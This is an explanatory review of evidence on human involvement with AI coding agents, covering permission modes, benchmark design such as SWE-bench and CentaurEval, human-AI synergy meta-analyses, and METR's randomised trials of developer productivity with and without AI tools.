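# Human-in-the-loop agents in software engineering: what the evidence shows about the value and cost of human presence

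## What a person in the loop does, and how the effect is measured

A coding agent is a language model that carries out a software task by repeatedly reading files, editing code and running commands. It changes the program directly, unlike a chatbot, whose user must copy its text into the program by hand. Agents can now finish many tasks unattended, but most people who use them still direct the work, approve parts of it or review the result. Engineers call a person a human in the loop when that person's input, approval or correction is part of how the task gets done. Whether the person is worth having depends on how much they improve the result and how much time and attention that takes. Most published scores for coding agents measure neither.

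### One task, from instruction to code change

Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the most widely used coding agents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that the agent repeats until it finishes: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a developer asks it to fix failing tests, the agent might run the project's tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the last one returned, and a single instruction can lead to dozens of steps. The developer ends up with a set of changed lines, which they can commit (record in the project's history) or submit to colleagues as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code.

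A person can enter this process at six places.

| Place in the task | What the person does | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Writes the instruction and any standing rules for the project | Yes, nothing starts without it |
| Approving a plan | Reads the proposed approach before any file changes, then accepts it or asks for another | Yes |
| Approving single actions | Allows or refuses one file edit or one shell command | Yes |
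| Answering questions | Supplies a fact or a preference that the agent lacks | Usually |
| Correcting midway | Interrupts, or sends a message while the agent works | No |
| Reviewing the result | Reads the changed code, then accepts, edits or rejects it | It has already finished |

At a checkpoint, the agent stops until a person answers, approves or corrects. Under monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and may step in. In Claude Code, for instance, the person can press Escape to cancel the running step immediately, or type a message that the agent reads once that step ends, before starting the next. (Anthropic uses "checkpoint" differently, for a saved copy of a file that allows an undo.) If the person stops paying attention, the agent waits at a checkpoint until someone returns, but under monitoring it keeps working even if it is making mistakes.

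Settings largely determine how many checkpoints a session contains. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode, in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent explores and proposes changes but normally cannot edit until the user accepts the plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions, and it also nudges the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. A new user who keeps the default settings therefore starts out monitoring the agent, with few checkpoints.

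Logs of real work show that people often correct agents, mostly after the agent has delivered something. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back on what it had delivered, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something did not work. The agents rarely stopped to ask anything. These developers are early adopters working on public code, and a language model labelled their messages, so the exact shares may not carry over to other users.

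### Why a benchmark score leaves the person out

The standard tests of coding agents do not involve a person. The best known, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), uses 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, that the project's maintainers had already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase, and it produces a change. The evaluators then run tests that the agent has never seen. Some of these failed before the maintainers' own fix and must now pass, and the rest passed before and must still pass. The score is a pass rate, the share of problems on which every test succeeds. Nobody answers a question, approves a plan or reads the code along the way, so comparing two agents' scores does not show what a developer would have contributed to either.

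Efforts to clean up the benchmark pushed it further in this direction. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems and flagged 38.3% for descriptions that left out something the solver needed. One issue reported that a function in scikit-learn ignored one of its settings. To pass, a solution had to raise a deprecation warning in exactly the words that the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. A maintainer could have supplied the wording in one short reply. OpenAI dropped such problems, along with those whose tests were unfair, and kept 500. That is a reasonable way to measure an agent working alone, but it removes the cases in which a person's answer would have mattered most.

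OpenAI has since stopped using the cleaned version, SWE-bench Verified, too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also reproduce some original fixes or problem details from memory. Better tests and new problems would fix those faults, but the benchmark would still not include a person working with the model.

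In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers rely on benchmarks that need no people because studies with human participants are expensive and hard to scale. They also argue that the subject will still matter once AI writes all the code, because human effort will move to specifying and evaluating, where many decisions depend on taste, an organisation's habits or something only one person knows. That seems right for tasks with open requirements, but the argument is much weaker for a bug whose correct fix anyone would recognise.

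Several 2026 benchmarks, including *SWE-INTERACT* and *UserSWE*, use a language model to simulate the developer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWE-Together* that this is useful because two agents can earn the same final score even if one worked from a rough request and the other needed a detailed specification and repeated reminders. They therefore count the user's corrections as well as the agent's passes.

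### The three comparisons

To find out what a person adds, an experimenter needs three scores on the same kind of task: the person alone (call it H), the agent alone (A), and the two together (T). CentaurEval, a benchmark for people, agents and pairs, allows all three. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two ways in which the pair can come out ahead:

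- augmentation, where T is higher than H, so the person does better with the AI than without it;
- synergy, where T is higher than both H and A, so the pair beats whichever of the two is stronger alone.

Augmentation and synergy can differ widely. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. That is augmentation of 14 points, but people with the AI were 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy of 9 points.

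Many studies of programming tools compare developers with a tool (T) to developers without it (H), which can show that the tool helps the developer. Finding out whether the developer helps the tool also requires measuring the tool alone (A). When the tool alone outperforms the developer alone, T minus A measures both the value of the human in the loop and synergy.

Experiments use different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues convert each result into Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a small correction for experiments with few participants:

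*g* = *J* × (mean of the pair − mean of the baseline) / pooled standard deviation

*J* is a number slightly below 1 that approaches 1 as the sample grows. The baseline is H for augmentation and the better of H and A for synergy. A *g* of 0.5 means the pair scored half a standard deviation above the baseline.

### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. They found 106, which yielded 370 effect sizes. On the measures the researchers chose, people with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

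Synergy varied by type of task. It was negative (−0.27) when participants chose among fixed options, such as diagnoses or categories, and positive (0.19) when they created something open-ended, though the second estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. The difference between the two kinds of task has stronger statistical support than the gain on creation tasks alone. Relative skill mattered even more. The pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI, while less skilled people overrule it in the wrong places.

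Much of what a person in the loop does is choose between a few options, such as allowing or refusing a command, or merging a change or sending it back. These are decision tasks, even though programming may look like creation, which would put it on the favourable side. As agents overtake their users on more kinds of code, the unfavourable result becomes the relevant one. However, the analysis may understate the value of human involvement because it excludes tasks that neither party could do alone. Software work has many such tasks, since the agent may lack a fact that only one employee knows.

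Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the original analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. Synergy was positive with such feedback (0.12) and negative without it (−0.17), though neither figure is reliably different from zero. The clearest loss came where the AI explained its answers and participants got no feedback (−0.31). The comparison is between studies that also differ in other ways, and none of them varied feedback deliberately. If the pattern holds, it would favour developers, who see tests pass or fail, over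 participants who label 30 images and get no feedback, though developers learn much less from a design flaw that surfaces a year later.

The largest update covers generative AI only. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search and screen the literature and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy −0.35, so newer models had not changed the pattern. Removing outlying experiments shrank the synergy loss to −0.20. Results were better where the person and the AI took different parts of the work, but the studies that divide labour may differ in other respects. People checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated pipeline. The synergy figure rests on 171 effect sizes, because in about nine cases out of ten researchers had not measured the AI alone. Most of the recent literature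 therefore cannot show whether the person was helping.

### What presence costs

Vaccaro and colleagues mostly measured the quality of results, and they urge researchers to also report completion time and monetary cost. There are four costs to count when a person works with a coding agent.

People working with agents spend their time writing instructions, reading output and correcting it. In the essay *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, the engineer Morris (2026) describes the reviewer as a bottleneck, because agents produce code faster than anyone can inspect it. Morris suspects that some teams spend more time specifying and reviewing than they save. Wang and colleagues report that agents' changes on SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the human reference fixes, so reviewers have more to read for the same repair.

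An agent at a checkpoint is idle until the person returns, and a person who has delegated a task may be idle until the agent reports back. Baumann and colleagues found that the longest 0.1% of agent turns lasted almost an hour, which is too long for most people to sit and watch.

The effect of interruptions is harder to measure. When an agent asks a question, the developer has to stop other work and recall what the agent's task was about before answering. Timing only the agent's task misses the time lost from that other work.

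Attention also wears down with use. Recchia and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and give too little attention to signs that it is not, and they cite a review that found mental load makes it worse. People who must repeatedly approve the same kind of request may stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. The obvious place to look for it is in permission prompts, which ask a person to approve a single command. Because of this fatigue, each extra checkpoint may make the others less useful.

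The same intervention can save time on a hard task and lose time on an easy one, as an invented example shows. A developer spends 10 minutes reading and correcting the agent's plan before it edits anything. If the agent fails, finding and repairing the damage takes the developer 60 minutes. The hard task is to change how a payment system handles partial refunds. The agent succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% after a plan review. The expected time is 0.6 × 60 = 36 minutes without the review and 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes with it, so the review saves 14 minutes. The easy task is to rename a field throughout the project, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time alone and 97% after a review. The expected time is 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes without the review and 10 + 0.03 × 60 = 11.8 minutes with it, so the developer loses almost 9 minutes.

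A review saves time when the gain in the success rate, multiplied by the time a failure takes to fix, exceeds the time the review takes. With these numbers, the gain has to be more than about 17 percentage points. The stakes of a task can matter as much as its difficulty. If a botched renaming reached customers and took 600 minutes to fix, the same 2-point gain would save 12 minutes on average, slightly more than the review takes.

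If the developer has one hard task and nine easy ones, at the original stakes, reviewing every plan leaves them about 65 minutes worse off than reviewing none. Reviewing only the plan for the hard task, the refund, leaves them 14 minutes better off, provided they can identify that task beforehand.

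## CentaurEval: people, agents and pairs on the same kind of task

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compared people working alone, a coding agent working alone, and the two working together. People working with the agent solved 31.11% of their tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the agent alone solved 0.67%. The agent helped the people, but its near-zero score alone comes largely from how the researchers selected the tasks, so the gap between the pair and the agent cannot be generalized to ordinary programming work.

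The name refers to "centaur evaluations", Haupt and Brynjolfsson's (2025) term in *Position* for tests in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that such tests would push AI development towards helping workers instead of replacing them, and would measure qualities like helpfulness directly. On their project page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they propose weighing the AI's computing budget against a budget of human minutes. They also acknowledge that studies with people cost money and are harder to reproduce than automated tests. Luo and colleagues report both tokens (the units of text a model processes) and human time, which is rare.

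### How the tasks hinder agents and slow people

CentaurEval has 45 task templates across three difficulty levels and three jobs: software developer, machine-learning engineer and data scientist. All the code is in Python. A language model turns each template into a task by filling in details such as data sizes, function names and a fictional company. For the tests without people, Luo and colleagues fixed a set of 450 tasks, ten from each template.

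Each template starts from an ordinary algorithmic problem. The researchers made it harder for agents by adding vague requirements, diagrams whose logic the solver has to extract, old code with little documentation, and business rules specific to one field. They made it harder for people by adding repetitive code, data parsing and configuration, and algorithms and libraries that university courses seldom teach. Solvers have one hour, so typing the tedious parts by hand puts them at a disadvantage.

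One task from the study is a variant of the puzzle game Clickomania, in which a player removes matching pairs from a grid and the remaining pieces fall into the gaps. The instructions omit what happens when a column becomes empty and only refer the solver to an old prototype. In the prototype's code, the neighbouring columns shift sideways. The prototype also contains a brute-force search that is far too slow for the real data.

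The agent first tried the task without guidance, but it copied the slow search, ran out of time and got the column rule wrong. The participant then told it to ignore the old search and use a greedy method, removing any available pair and looking again. This was still too slow, because the program rescanned the whole board after every move. The agent proposed keeping a queue of only the rows and columns that the last move had affected, and wrote about 200 lines of code to do it. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, the agent fixed them, and the solution passed.

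The participant knew nothing about the task that the agent could not have read. This holds across the benchmark, because expert reviewers approved a task only if its files contained all the necessary background. A person can therefore contribute judgement about which material matters, but not private facts, such as what a customer asked for last week. Of the two, a better model is more likely to supply the judgement itself.

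Some of the difficulty is artificial. Luo and colleagues print shortened versions of three tasks, each with a note that the original is "more verbose to make it hard for LLM parsing". The easiest is to count the whole numbers up to *n* whose binary form reads the same in both directions, and the shortened text states that problem completely. An engineer who restates a wordy request in plain terms does something useful, but whoever wrote the request could have done the same. The study did not test the agents on the shortened versions, which would have separated the effect of wordiness from that of real ambiguity. Participants, however, rated the tasks 4.07 out of 5 for realism, though most were students.

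### The rule for admitting a template

A template entered the benchmark only if the baseline model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, passed at most one of 20 tasks from it, attempting each task once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to pass at most one of ten tasks each. Across the 45 final templates, Claude Sonnet 4 passed about 3 of 900 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 1 of 450, and GPT-4.1 passed none. Claude Sonnet 4 failed every attempt on 42 of the templates.

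Luo and colleagues also define a suitable task as one on which the pair scores clearly higher than the person alone, but they did not run trials to screen templates for this. Two experts solved a sample of the tasks by hand to confirm that they were solvable, and judged whether each one called for interpretation. The only numerical filter was on the agent's score.

### Four conditions and 45 participants

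The study compared four conditions:

- People alone, without any AI.
- The agent alone. GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, worked in its agent mode from the written instructions, read the results of the visible tests and retried up to 25 times.
- The agent with procedural help. A researcher could repair the surroundings, for example by switching to the right software environment, installing a library that the project had listed or freeing a network port. Comments on the solution itself were off limits.
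- People with Copilot, which they could use however they liked.

A solution counted as a pass only if it succeeded on every hidden test, including limits on running time and memory. The researchers also recorded the share of tests each solution passed.

Each of the 45 participants did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, in two sessions 24 hours apart, giving 90 trials in each condition. The researchers varied the task order and had different people attempt the same problem with and without Copilot, so neither practice nor easier problems should favour one condition.

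Luo and colleagues call the participants expert users and checked their skill with interviews and public profiles. The participants were all East Asian students or recent graduates aged 19 to 26. They had done 1.47 internships on average, and 84.4% used language models for coding every day. Experienced developers have read more old code and vague requirements, which might help them do better alone or get more out of Copilot. This sample can't show which effect is larger.

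Participants with Copilot used Claude Sonnet 4. For the conditions without participants, the researchers added Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were the leading models available in Copilot's agent mode on 26 July 2025. None of the four added models passed more than 0.22% of the tasks alone.

### The results

The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. The counts follow from the published percentages and the number of trials.

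| | People alone | Agent alone | Agent with procedural help | People with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks passed | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 2 of 150 (1.3%) | 6 of 150 (4.0%) | 13 of 30 (43.3%) |
| Medium tasks passed | 4 of 30 (13.3%) | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 4 of 150 (2.7%) | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |
| Hard tasks passed | 2 of 30 (6.7%) | 0 of 150 (0%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 7 of 30 (23.3%) |
| All tasks passed | 17 of 90 (18.89%) | 3 of 450 (0.67%) | 13 of 450 (2.89%) | 28 of 90 (31.11%) |
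| 95% confidence interval | 12.1–28.2% | 0.23–1.94% | 1.70–4.88% | 22.5–41.3% |
| Average share of tests passed | 33.5% | 19.2% | 30.1% | 50.3% |
| Tokens per task | 0 | 0.50 million | 0.52 million | 2.20 million |

With Copilot, people passed 11 more trials out of 90 than they did alone, a gain of 12 percentage points. Because people alone did better than the agent alone, this gain is both the augmentation (over people alone) and the synergy (over the better of the two alone). Adding a person to the agent raised the pass rate much more, by 30 points, or by 28 compared with an agent that had procedural help.

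The confidence intervals for people with and without Copilot overlap, so the claim that Copilot helped rests on a paired comparison. Luo and colleagues used a sign test, which ignores pairs where both conditions gave the same result and calculates how likely so uneven a split among the rest would be if each pair were equally likely to favour either condition. A split of 13 pairs favouring Copilot and 2 favouring working alone would produce their p-value of 0.00739 and match the difference of 11 passes. They do not specify whether a pair consists of one participant's own tasks or two attempts at the same template. Comparing the two pass rates directly, without pairing, raises the p-value to about 0.06. Copilot probably helped these participants, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

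The evidence on difficulty is weaker still. Luo and colleagues conclude that the pairs' advantage is most pronounced on the hardest tasks, but the gap there is 7 passes against 2, which is compatible with chance (p of about 0.15 on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts). They also conclude that the pairs' performance stays stable as difficulty rises, but the pairs' pass rate fell from 43.3% on easy tasks to 23.3% on hard ones.

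CentaurEval also concludes that collaboration solves tasks that neither people nor language models can solve alone. People working alone passed some tasks at every level, though, and nobody attempted the same problem both alone and in a pair. The data show that pairs succeed more often, but not that any particular task was impossible for a person alone.

The study also claims that agents have become partners in reasoning, based mainly on participants' reports. Twelve of the 15 best performers said that Copilot had suggested a fundamentally different approach to a problem, compared with 11 of the other 30. Stronger programmers may be better at recognising a good suggestion. Participants' confidence in their solutions rose by 1.6 points on a five-point scale when they had Copilot, although 62 of the 90 solutions they produced with it failed.

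### What a solved task cost

Luo and colleagues counted every failed trial as 60 minutes, and on that basis the average trial took 3,203 seconds alone and 2,791 seconds with Copilot. Multiplied by 90 trials, that is 80 hours of human time without Copilot and 70 hours with it. Dividing by the number of passes gives the human time per solved task:

- people alone: 80 hours ÷ 17 passes ≈ 4.7 hours;
- people with Copilot: 70 hours ÷ 28 passes ≈ 2.5 hours.

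Some participants gave up or submitted a wrong answer before the hour ended, so these figures are somewhat too high. A separate breakdown by job type, which appears to use the actual times, gives about 4.1 hours without Copilot and 2.3 with it. By either estimate, Copilot nearly halved the human time per solved task, mainly because more attempts succeeded.

The reported times should be treated with caution. Each failure counts as exactly 3,600 seconds, so the average time of the successful trials can be calculated from the published averages. For people alone, it is 1,497 seconds on easy tasks, 1,500 on medium ones and 1,485 on hard ones. For people with Copilot, it is 1,002, 994 and 1,003. Averages for groups of 2 to 13 people solving problems of quite different difficulty would normally vary far more. Luo and colleagues do not comment on the pattern, and until someone checks the raw logs,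 the pass counts are safer evidence.

The pairs used 2.20 million tokens per task, more than four times as many as the agent alone. But they used about 7 million tokens per solved task, compared with about 75 million for the agent, though the agent's figure is based on only three passes. Giving the agent more attempts would not have closed the gap, since Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate was still only 3.11% with ten tries at each task.

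Participants gave the tasks nearly their full attention. They exchanged an average of 57 turns with Copilot on easy tasks and 70 on hard ones, so even those who used the full hour sent about one message a minute. This is much more involvement than approving a plan or reading a finished change. In some failed trials, participants let Copilot pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 minutes before checking its work. In others, they accepted its misreading of the task and continued from there. CentaurEval did not compare different amounts of involvement, so it cannot show how much of this attention was necessary.

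### How task selection produces apparent synergy

An invented example shows the effect of keeping only the tasks that an agent fails. Suppose that, of 100 ordinary programming tasks, the agent alone solves 70, a developer alone solves 40, and the two together solve 68. The pair solves 10 of the 30 tasks the agent failed, but only 58 of the 70 the agent solved, because the developer sometimes overrules it wrongly or runs out of time. The pair does slightly worse than the agent on the full set, but better on the 30 tasks that researchers would keep.

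Now suppose the researcher keeps only the 30 tasks that the agent failed, so the agent scores 0%. If the developer alone solves 6 of them, the developer scores 20% and the pair 33%. These scores are close to CentaurEval's, even though in this example adding the developer makes the overall result worse.

CentaurEval leaves out all the tasks that the agent can do, so its scores don't show whether developers would help or hold back Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary work. HiL-Bench, a test with a simulated person, has the same limit because it also selects tasks that agents fail.

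The comparison between people with and without Copilot suffers less from this problem because the researchers did not screen out tasks that people could solve, and they measured both scores in the same experiment. But they added the tedious work so that people would benefit from handing it over, so the 12-point gain may overstate how much Copilot would add on less repetitive work.

The share of tests passed is a useful second measure because the filter applied only to complete passes. The agent with procedural help scored 30.1%, almost level with people alone at 33.5%, and it was slightly ahead of them on medium tasks. Its code was often partly right but seldom completely right. The pairs were still clearly ahead at 50.3%, but their lead over the agent was 20 points, down from 28 on complete passes.

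Small procedural fixes, such as installing a missing library, raised the agent's passes from 3 to 13 in 450 attempts and its share of tests passed by 11 percentage points. Some of the value people added in the study came from keeping the agent running, which better tools could do even if the agent's reasoning did not improve.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a person depends on the model, so a task that requires a person's guidance today may not require it next year. They present the benchmark partly as a way to track this change, which is a sensible use for it. The 0.67% therefore applies to models from mid-2025, on tasks chosen because those models failed them.

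### What newer models would change

The best-known measure of how fast agents have improved since then comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) describes the first results, from March 2025, which drew on 170 tasks and 13 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

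CentaurEval also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked alone on 450 tasks with a one-hour limit and passed none at the first attempt. Most people failed within the hour too, so the tasks are longer than an hour by METR's definition, and a success rate below half is not surprising. But zero is lower than task length alone would suggest, which fits with the tasks having been chosen because models of that generation failed them.

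*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. If horizons had merely kept doubling every seven months, the 59 minutes of March 2025 would have become about 7 hours by November 2026, compared with the one hour CentaurEval allowed per task.

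Length is only part of what makes CentaurEval hard. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. One is that automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended problems and value judgements. CentaurEval also scores automatically, but its instructions are deliberately unclear, so a long horizon on well-defined tasks does not guarantee success on it. Newer METR results support this, as its staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful (Newsroom America). Scattered requirements also remain hard. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agents of late 2026 fully completed fewer than 8% of assignments in a simulated software company.

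Current agents would probably solve a good share of CentaurEval's templates unaided, because the files contain everything the solver needs. It is harder to predict how the pairs would do, because a model that is better at a task is not necessarily better at helping someone else do it. Nagaraj (2026), in *CentaurBench*, tested both abilities on seven kinds of work, and the model that did best on its own was not the best assistant on five of them. The worker receiving the help was a weaker language model, so the result may not apply to people. But in experiments with people, Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner.

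No rerun of CentaurEval with newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026. A rerun would not be expensive, since Luo and colleagues paid their participants about $1,800 in total and spent $480 on Copilot subscriptions, and testing the agents alone requires only the released tasks. But newer models may have been trained on those tasks, so a rerun would need fresh ones generated from the same templates. It should also keep all 45 templates, including those that agents can now solve. If the researchers applied their admission rule again and replaced the solved ones, the agent's score would return to nearly zero, hiding the change the benchmark is meant to track.

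## METR's trials of experienced developers with and without AI tools

METR paid experienced developers to do work they had already planned on their own projects, rather than tasks written to defeat agents, as in CentaurEval. It randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. A follow-up with later tools suggests that AI saved time, but the size of the saving is unclear because many developers avoided the tasks and conditions needed to measure it.

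### How the first trial worked

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report on 16 developers who completed 246 tasks. The developers contributed regularly to open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

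Each developer listed real issues from the project, splitting up any that would take more than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip assigned each issue to a condition. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour either way.

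Defining the tasks before randomly assigning them matters because AI can inflate measures of output such as lines of code and pull requests. A developer with AI may write longer code or split one change into three without getting more done.

Developers reported the time they spent working before a colleague reviewed the pull request and the time they spent afterwards making the changes the reviewer requested. They also recorded their screens. On the issues with recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' reports, so faulty memory does not explain the result.

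The researchers estimated the effect with a regression:

log(*T*) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

*T* is the time an issue took, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast is a proxy for difficulty. The percentage change in time is *e*^*β* − 1, which came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder issues to the AI condition, and the regression corrects for that. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Still, the interval nearly reaches zero, and 16 people is a small sample.

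### Felt speed and measured speed

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A 60-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
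| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

After many hours of using the tools, the developers barely revised their view that AI saved them time. They were better at judging which issues suited AI, which did not slow them down on the third of issues where they had forecast the largest savings. They may have felt faster partly because the work felt easier. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

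Developers have since reported much larger speedups. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, probably because AI makes it easier to do things that were not worth doing before. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence. AI tools have improved a great deal since early 2025, but polls like these can't show how much time the tools save.

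### Where the extra time went

The researchers labelled what developers were doing, at intervals of about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours of recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output, reviewing it, and sitting idle with no activity on the screen.

Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on issues where AI was allowed, and waiting took about 4%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is roughly 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. The total of 16 minutes is close to the 19-minute increase, but AI also saved some time on coding and searching, so prompting and idle time must have offset that saving.

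Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions Cursor generated, and they still spent time prompting, waiting for and reading the ones they rejected. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing everything and writing the code by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and all the developers said they had to modify it.

The setting explains part of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of issue they knew best. They also relied on knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking lines had to stay to support older data. By contrast, a developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes are recorded) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues warn that these subgroup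 comparisons are only suggestive, and that AI might well bring large gains on small new projects.

People still spend time checking the work of newer agents. For *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), researchers asked users of coding agents what had lost them time. Of 67 substantive answers, 49% described output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or poor, 21% described prompting and steering, and 18% described verification. These percentages are shares of answers and do not measure the time lost to each problem. Among technical users, 51% said agents had lowered their mental load and 31% said agents had raised it.

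### The follow-up, and the tasks that went missing

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change in task time.

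METR calls these results an unreliable signal, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who participated said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others submitted such tasks but failed to complete them when randomly assigned to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made manual work less attractive.

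The measured time saving falls when developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI halves the time on 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 15%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that AI would speed up, the trial contains 80 tasks, only 10 of which benefit, and the measured saving is about 6%.

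METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves. A bias in that direction is plausible, since developers in the first trial could tell which tasks suited AI. The size of the bias is much harder to establish, because the same developers had badly overestimated how much time AI would save them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates a saving of about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour large gains.

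The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. Large, open-ended work also stayed out because it was hard to describe as a neat issue. The 19% result applies to early-2025 tools used on modest, well-defined tasks in projects the developers knew thoroughly.

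### Larger and newer trials

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* provides the largest published randomised evidence, but it studies an older kind of tool. It pools three company experiments in which 4,867 developers either did or did not receive an assistant that suggests code as they type. The assistant raised output by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. Because the assistant is not an agent, the result is weak evidence about newer tools.

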